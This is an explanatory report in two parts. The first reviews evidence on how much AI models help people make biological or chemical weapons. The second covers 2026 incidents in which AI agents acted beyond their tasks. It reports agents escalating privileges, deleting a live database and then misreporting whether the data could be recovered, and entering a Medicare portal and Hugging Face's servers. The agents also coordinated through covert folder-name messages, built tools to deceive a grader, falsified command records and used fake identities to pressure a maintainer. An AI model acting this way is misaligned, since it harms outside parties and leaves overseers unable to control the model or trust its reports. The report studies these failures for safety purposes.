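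In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a long procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to a weapon need only the easier skills. The estimates come from the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so they are informed opinion rather than measurements.

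The main difficulty with chemical weapons is quantity, because the number of victims depends on how much of the chemical the attacker can make and spread. Making a large amount takes equipment and controlled ingredients, and it can poison the maker. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained chemists, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a pandemic would.

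There is much less evidence about AI and chemical weapons, because nearly all the trials concern biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes a demonstration in which a drug-discovery model, set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. But a proposed molecule still has to be manufactured, and attackers already know of poisons that are toxic enough. General-purpose models are also improving at chemistry. By 2025 the best scored up to 60% above PhD-level experts on AISI's biology questions, and their chemistry scores were catching up. Nobody has shown how much this helps someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

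### Early trials of attack planning

RAND and OpenAI published the first well-known controlled trials in January 2024. RAND asked 15 small teams to plan a large biological attack, gave some of them an AI model in addition to the internet, and had experts score the plans. Scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The models were public ones that sometimes refused to help, so the trial partly measured their safeguards.

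OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use GPT-4. Experts scored their answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic ran a trial with 30 experts and also found no significant uplift.

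Developers have long since replaced those models, so the results are weak evidence about present danger. The larger gain among the biologists in OpenAI's study could be chance, but experts may benefit more because they can tell which of a model's answers to trust. Later studies have raised the same possibility.

### The virology test and Anthropic's decision in 2025

By 2025 models were scoring far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus laboratories, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. The experts averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to consult anything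 except colleagues and AI.

The result was surprising because the questions were about troubleshooting, which people had thought relied on knowledge that experts have but don't write down. It showed that a model could give some of that knowledge to someone who asked the right question.

Anthropic tested how much its models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4, so Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards in May 2025.

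The decision was a precaution, and the trial could not have justified much more than that. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had very small groups, in which two unusually able people can change the uplift ratio considerably. The trial also scored the quality of plans, and a plan with a much higher score can still contain an error that would make it fail. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with 8 people and found no evidence of uplift.

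### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet.

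The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Active Site told participants what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

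The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results weakly suggest that AI helped people get started and get further. They deserve less weight than the main result, because researchers who make many comparisons will usually find some that favour AI by chance.

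The main result is weak, however, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

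*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared five staff who had AI with five who did not. None had laboratory experience. The AI group tended to do better, but with only ten people, this is very weak evidence.

### Novices at a computer

Researchers from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio tested 57 novices on tasks that need only a computer. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI or without it throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers.

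Overall, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert average of 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of the people with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

In one task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based. The AI advantage seen on other tasks disappeared, and participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate that comparison. Still, it suggests that much of the help on other tasks came from finding the right information, and an attacker who already had a good source would not need that help.

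AISI asked novices to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those using the internet alone. AISI had also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring matched what works in practice.

AISI reports that novices in its laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, so these studies can't settle the disagreement. The heavier users might also have succeeded more often because determined people ask more questions and work harder. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more did no better at the cell task.

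### Why large gains on paper can shrink in the laboratory

Specialists write test questions in precise terms and include everything the model needs to answer them. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which detail matters, and 40% of the AI group in Active Site's trial never gave a model a picture. Zhang and colleagues found that even outside the lab, people don't get all the help a model could give. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%.

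People also need to see some of the lab work done in order to learn it. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This counts against AI as a teacher of manual skills, but it also means the comparison group already had good teaching from YouTube.

The models themselves were another obstacle, perhaps a larger one than they first appeared. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which people first had to solve the purely computational problem of choosing the right pieces and method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so it seemed that the other 44 had lacked the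 manual skill to complete it.

According to the notebooks, many people had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when the 12 are counted out of 56. The true rate for an ordinary beginner with the right pieces and method is probably somewhat lower than 41%, since people who choose correctly may also be better at lab work. Even so, bad advice from the models evidently caused some of the failures that others had attributed to a lack of practical skill.

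Better models may help people more than the models in the trial did, because a lack of manual skill was not the only problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors and cope better with badly worded questions.

The statistics also explain part of the gap, because the studies report different kinds of ratio. Two of the largest figures are odds ratios, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of people can write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, their odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a 54% chance, so AI has multiplied the number of people who succeed by 2.7, not 4.7. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues give a figure of 4.16 for their study as a whole, but a rise from 5% to 17% is a little over threefold.

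| Study | Task | What the ratio compares | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Writing a feasible protocol | Odds | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based biology | Odds | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | Chance | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task | Chance | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

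Both laboratory intervals include 1, so they are compatible with AI making no difference, while both intervals for written tasks lie well above 1. For the three core tasks, the interval is compatible with success rates with AI from under 2% to about 17%, compared with 6.6% for the internet group. That range is too wide to conclude that AI did not help. But the laboratory data make a fourfold gain unlikely, so the difference between the written and laboratory results is probably real, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

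Active Site's trial could also make a real attack look easier or harder than it would be. Participants were given a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to arrange. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, while a real attacker could take a year or recruit a friend with a biology degree.

### What the models of 2026 add

The best follow-up would be to repeat the trial with the latest models. The developer Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the trial it has completed, novices only planned how to reconstruct a virus. They had help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, without knowing which. Because the trial compared two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with having no AI. It was also too small for a statistically significant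 result.

Trials with experts have shown clearer gains. Anthropic ran one as part of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did so well in AISI's cyber tests. In the trial, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

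Anthropic has since become more worried. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The company assessed the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, in September, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model states that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

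These are judgements about the model's ability, and the public gets a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its products, but it is not obvious whether that interest favours alarming findings, which can advertise a model's power but also invite regulation. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion relies heavily on tests that need a lot of work from human experts. That will become a problem as models improve faster than companies can recruit experts.

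The focus on novices may also be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can spot a bad answer. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novice uplift is the wrong measure for the largest risks. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each starts much closer to success. If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, a novice's might rise from one in a million to two in a million and a skilled person's from 1% to 2%, an increase ten thousand times as large. No published trial has measured how much AI helps experienced people do this kind of work in a laboratory.

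### Agents that run biological software

Biologists use specialised software to predict, for example, how a change to a gene will affect a protein. Such tools can be more dangerous than a chatbot when a skilled person uses them. Using them well takes training, because the user has to choose the right tool, format the data, write short programs to connect the tools, and interpret technical results. An AI agent can do much of this work for the user.

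The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, distinguishes two effects of AI agents. They could let less skilled people use biological tools that now require experts, and by searching through far more possible designs than a person could, they could raise the worst harm that experts can cause. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that testing agents and biological tools separately can miss what they do together.

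The evidence for the first effect is stronger, though still preliminary. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), found that agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools, and recommended targeted tests of whether they can also design things with them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes agents that beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at writing instructions for laboratory robots. They also beat the experts at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. As recently as 2025, AISI found that models could retrieve the genetic sequences they needed but struggled to assemble a complete design.

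This matters for interpreting the Active Site trial. An agent could now do tasks like choosing the right pieces of DNA from start to finish, without relying on a beginner to describe the problem. The beginner would still have to do the lab work by hand, though cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers using automated equipment, could do some of it. The Forum expects agents to coordinate such work in the near future, but its brief is a forecast and gives no example of misuse.

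Agents also weaken some existing protections. The Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a biological tool, and it warns that agents might rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. It therefore places more weight on other checks, especially screening of DNA orders. Screening can stop an attacker regardless of which model they used. If agents are getting better at evading screening, suppliers will have to keep improving it. Updated screening software can already detect some sequences that AI has disguised.

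### How likely is a mass-casualty attack?

Terrorists have rarely used biological or chemical weapons. A sect in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in 1984 and made about 750 people ill, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use biological weapons before its nerve-gas attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who had no help from AI. No terrorist group is known to have killed a thousand people with a biological or chemical weapon.

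Going 50 years without an attack that killed 100,000 people doesn't rule out a small risk of one. If the chance of such an attack were 0.3% a year, the probability of seeing none in 50 years would be 86%. Even at 1.5% a year, it would be 47%. We also can't infer much from historical frequency about how the risk changes when a new technology arrives.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. This includes outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents as well as terrorism. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers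 ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

The same people predicted the Active Site results before seeing them, and most overestimated how much AI would help. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate. After learning the results, the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.2%.

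The forecasters also said that if 25% of an AI group and 5% of an internet group succeeded in a future trial, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. Five times as much success in the laboratory would thus only roughly double or triple the estimated risk, depending on the starting estimate, presumably because an attacker also has to want to do it, get the materials and deliver the weapon. But their median prediction was that only 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, since models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

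An earlier survey by the institute, published in 2025, asked more directly about AI and countermeasures. The median expert put the yearly chance of a similar outbreak at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on models were also in place. Tests for the institute indicated that a model had already matched such a team by April 2025, yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. The surveys used different forecasters, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that the fivefold rise was a rough guess about an unfamiliar situation. The estimated benefit of countermeasures is equally rough, though blocking several stages at once would plausibly help.

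The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur. Such predictions may help governments decide where to look for threats, though they don't show how large the risk is.

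### Are skill and intent the real obstacles?

Sceptics doubt that many terrorists would choose biological or chemical weapons even with expert help. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. An attacker who can drive a truck into a crowd has little reason to spend a year learning to grow a virus that might infect him. In a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, the writer therefore urges AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical and biological ones.

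On this view, AI removes an obstacle that wasn't stopping many people. The laboratory evidence gives the argument some support, because most of the novices failed with or without AI. MIT Technology Review Japan reports that many scientists also think current protections are adequate.

Direct evidence about intent is scarce. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) recounts five cases, described by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that worried the company. Such research can have medical or defensive purposes, so the cases don't establish that anyone was planning an attack. But they suggest that the people worth watching may be trained scientists rather than the novices in most of the trials. In October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned more generally that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to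 EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

The main reply to the sceptics is that the worst outcome could be bad enough to matter even if it is unlikely. Anthropic prioritises the risk, citing its "high consequences and increasing plausibility". If an outbreak that kills 100,000 people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the average toll is 300 deaths a year, which is small beside many ordinary dangers. If the outbreak killed 10 million, the average would be 30,000 a year, and a rise in the chance to 0.7% would add another 40,000. A typical year would still have no deaths, so looking only at what terrorists usually do leaves out most of the expected harm, provided that an outbreak on that scale is possible and the estimates are roughly right.

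Skill and intent are also less independent than sceptics assume. Some people who want to cause mass death have presumably never tried because they expected to fail, and more of them may try if AI makes success look more likely. Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can have the intent, the money and some scientific training and still fail because it lacks the right expertise. Such a group would benefit more from an expert adviser than someone planning a truck attack would.

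Sceptics are probably right that AI gives the typical terrorist little help in making a biological or chemical weapon. But the case for worry depends on a very small number of capable people for whom a lack of expertise is the last serious obstacle. AI is reducing that obstacle fastest in planning and design, and more slowly, or at least less measurably, in laboratory work.

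## How often do AI systems do things nobody asked for?

Nobody knows how often AI systems take unrequested actions in everyday use. In one British government test of seven models, agents running on the worst model took serious unrequested actions in about a fifth of their runs, while those running on five of the others took none. In June 2026, an agent reached non-public files on an Australian government website, and in July other agents broke into a private company's systems. Most of these agents had hard or impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and little supervision, so the incidents show that such behaviour can happen but are poor evidence of how common it is in everyday use.

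### How serious are unrequested actions?

In the mildest cases, an agent does damage as a side effect of its work. On 4 July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI sent so much traffic to an internal server that it stopped working. OpenAI reports that some of them were also misusing the server in worse ways, but the outage was a by-product.

Exceeding permissions is more serious. During training, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched the computer, found that its browser had more privileges than it needed, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. This would be wrong even if nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

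Acting against a stated instruction is worse still, because the user has foreseen the problem and tried to prevent it. In a well-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test and live databases separate.

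The most serious cases harm outsiders, who never agreed to the risk and cannot supervise the agent. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model assigned to research healthcare costs got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that the model saw patients' records.

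This scale measures how far an agent exceeds its authority, not how much damage it does. Lemkin probably suffered more from his agent than the Australian government did from OpenAI's. If the café owner's agent cancels her fire insurance to save money and the café then burns down, she loses the café and gets no insurance payout, even though the agent used only the access she gave it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

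In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one particular flaw in the program. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, many of which worked for days. Each should have been isolated from the others and from the internet, but they all downloaded software from the same internal server.

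Some of the exercises were impossible because the permitted flaw did not give access to the flag. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these found that it could create folders on the shared server and that other agents could see their names. It put a request for help in a folder name. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages in this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

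The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, and could have gotten a perfect score by submitting it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their records and disqualify any agent that had found the flag by a forbidden method. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, although OpenAI was not running any such check.

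The agents organised themselves, and one with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, such as replacing the practice programs with easier ones, falsifying the agents' own records and tampering with the grading. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise so that the others could learn from the results. METR found falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases were small trials.

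The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of earlier tests, which could reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal private files, and that afternoon another agent began running its own commands on the servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They took passwords, some private data and four private collections of code.

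About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the message board for at least four hours. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over four and a half days, including two and a half days inside its own systems. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

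### What seemed to move the agents

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR analysed this reasoning for 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about the grader or gaining access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were hoping to find something useful.

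Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it might be unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), although this agent had supplied the stolen login details. A third reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that did.

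These findings are approximate. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and METR noticed that they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour. But the main finding about the grader rests on the investigated agents' actions as well as their words, since they spent days building tools to deceive it.

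### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a similar message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another board, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the server. Staff took it offline, wiped the messages, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

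Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents had by then taken control of some research systems. OpenAI staff investigated and found Hugging Face login details among the files the agents had saved. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that two of these logins matched ones the intruder had stolen.

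OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and its monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test. A human attacker could have used the stolen passwords during that week. These agents did nothing further with Hugging Face after it locked them out, but OpenAI could not have known that at the time.

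### The other incidents of summer 2026

On 28 July AISI, the British institute that had tested models on practice networks, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people. The agents had to solve a hacking exercise and could use the internet, mainly to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the worst behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then used several fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

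The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and shut down every run within an hour. By then the agents had been active for about three days. One had left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

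The legal news service Out-Law reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted, days before AISI's announcement, that their models were behind cybersecurity incidents.

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister on 7 September, describes what the cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had in common. People gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or information about its surroundings, and left it alone for hours or days. The agent chose its own method. In various cases, agents got around technical controls, entered real systems, set up channels to coordinate with one another and tried to get people to do things for them.

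Narayan also listed mitigating facts. Every case arose during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some test environments had configuration errors, and some tasks were impossible. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation and kept acting on that premise after they reached the real internet. Narayan judged that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

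The lowered safeguards matter most when judging the products people can buy. After the break-in, OpenAI reran ExploitGym exercises with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the size of the drop suggests the original test conditions contributed a great deal to the attacks.

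Thinking they were in a simulation is a weaker excuse for the agents' behavior. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its agents understood they were dealing with real people. At Hugging Face, one agent described what it had found as "a massive real HF security breach artifact", and others wrote that they had no authority to touch the company's systems. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior either, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

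The Medicare case became known after Narayan's statement. It weakens the argument that these incidents were side effects of testing models' hacking skills, because the agent's task was the sort of research an ordinary customer might request. Narayan's point about development settings still holds. OpenAI found the case in mid-August while reviewing old training and test activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

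### Why agents do it

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A grader that checks only the result rewards successful cheating as much as honest work. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. The agent that took over a computer to change the time on a post was also rewarded.

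OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common during the runs that produced the research model. It says it had fixed the vast majority of the cheats it observed, but new ones appear as tasks get more complex. Developers also can't simply punish every unexpected method, because customers often want an agent that finds a clever shortcut.

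Vague instructions also contribute. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. But clear instructions about the task are not always enough. OpenAI's agents knew which flaw they had to use, but they used something else and went to great lengths to hide it. General rules of conduct may work better. The instructions OpenAI gives its commercial coding agent encourage it to stay within bounds, and they were part of the set-up that sharply reduced attacks. OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from the instructions.

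Long unsupervised runs give an agent more time to go wrong. If an agent had a 1% chance of taking a harmful unrequested step in each hour, the chance would be about 8% over an eight-hour day and about 51% over three days. In practice, the hourly chance may rise during a run, because an agent is likely to try permitted methods first. OpenAI found that its agents turned to more forbidden methods as they went on, and that those with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

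Impossible tasks make unrequested actions more likely, since an agent that doesn't give up will eventually have only forbidden methods left. ExploitGym has 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 (22% of the total) made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

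When many agents work together, one agent's discovery becomes available to all. If only one agent in 10,000 would leave messages in folder names on its own, about two out of 20,000 separate agents would do it. But if the others can read those messages, hundreds may copy the idea, as happened at OpenAI. The group can also make misconduct look normal, and some agents treated the message board as an authority that could approve or forbid an action.

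OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this led them to cooperate through improvised channels too. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but there was a sharp rise in serious cases, such as agents passing on data that other agents should not have had.

This account of the causes is plausible, but most of it comes from OpenAI's review of its own records. METR agreed not to investigate how training had produced the behaviour. It wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused it and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

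### Measured rates

AISI's test is the most useful source of rates because AISI reviewed all 122 runs, not only the alarming ones. It found 19 unrequested actions in 10 runs, with two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 in runs of Mythos 5. METR's figures cover only agents that had found the message board or shown other signs of involvement, a group selected for misbehaviour.

| Source | What the investigators counted | Number | Share |
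|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos 5 runs with an unrequested action | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol runs with an unrequested action | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI | Runs of five other models with an unrequested action | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| METR | Agents already using the message board that joined the attack | Over 480 of 533 | Over 90% |
| METR | Transcripts with falsified records of commands | At least 96 of about 1,300 | About 7% |

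The samples in AISI's test are small. With 9 cases in 43 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%. Zero cases in 44 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. These ranges assume that the runs were independent, which is doubtful because some agents used accounts that others had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort to get its code accepted, so counting actions instead of runs would make the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

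In the Hugging Face case, the share of agents that attacked depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", then the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total. Among agents that were already using the message board, the share was over 90%. The lower figure is the better guide to how often a single agent given such a task will end up in an attack, but the risk can be much higher once agents have found one another.

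OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, like relative uplift, means little without the starting rate. If half of all runs would otherwise attack an outside system, one in 200 still would after the reduction, compared with one in 100,000 if the starting rate were one in 1,000.

### Why incident counts can't give an everyday rate

To calculate a rate for everyday use, we would need to know how many unrequested actions occur and how many tasks agents carry out. Published incidents are a poor guide to the number of unrequested actions, because somebody has to notice and report each one. OpenAI took a week to learn about the Hugging Face incident and about two months to learn about the Medicare one, which it found only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its records. A cluster of reports in one summer may therefore be partly the result of more searching.

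A small business whose agent deletes a folder may never work out what happened, or may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose such incidents. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

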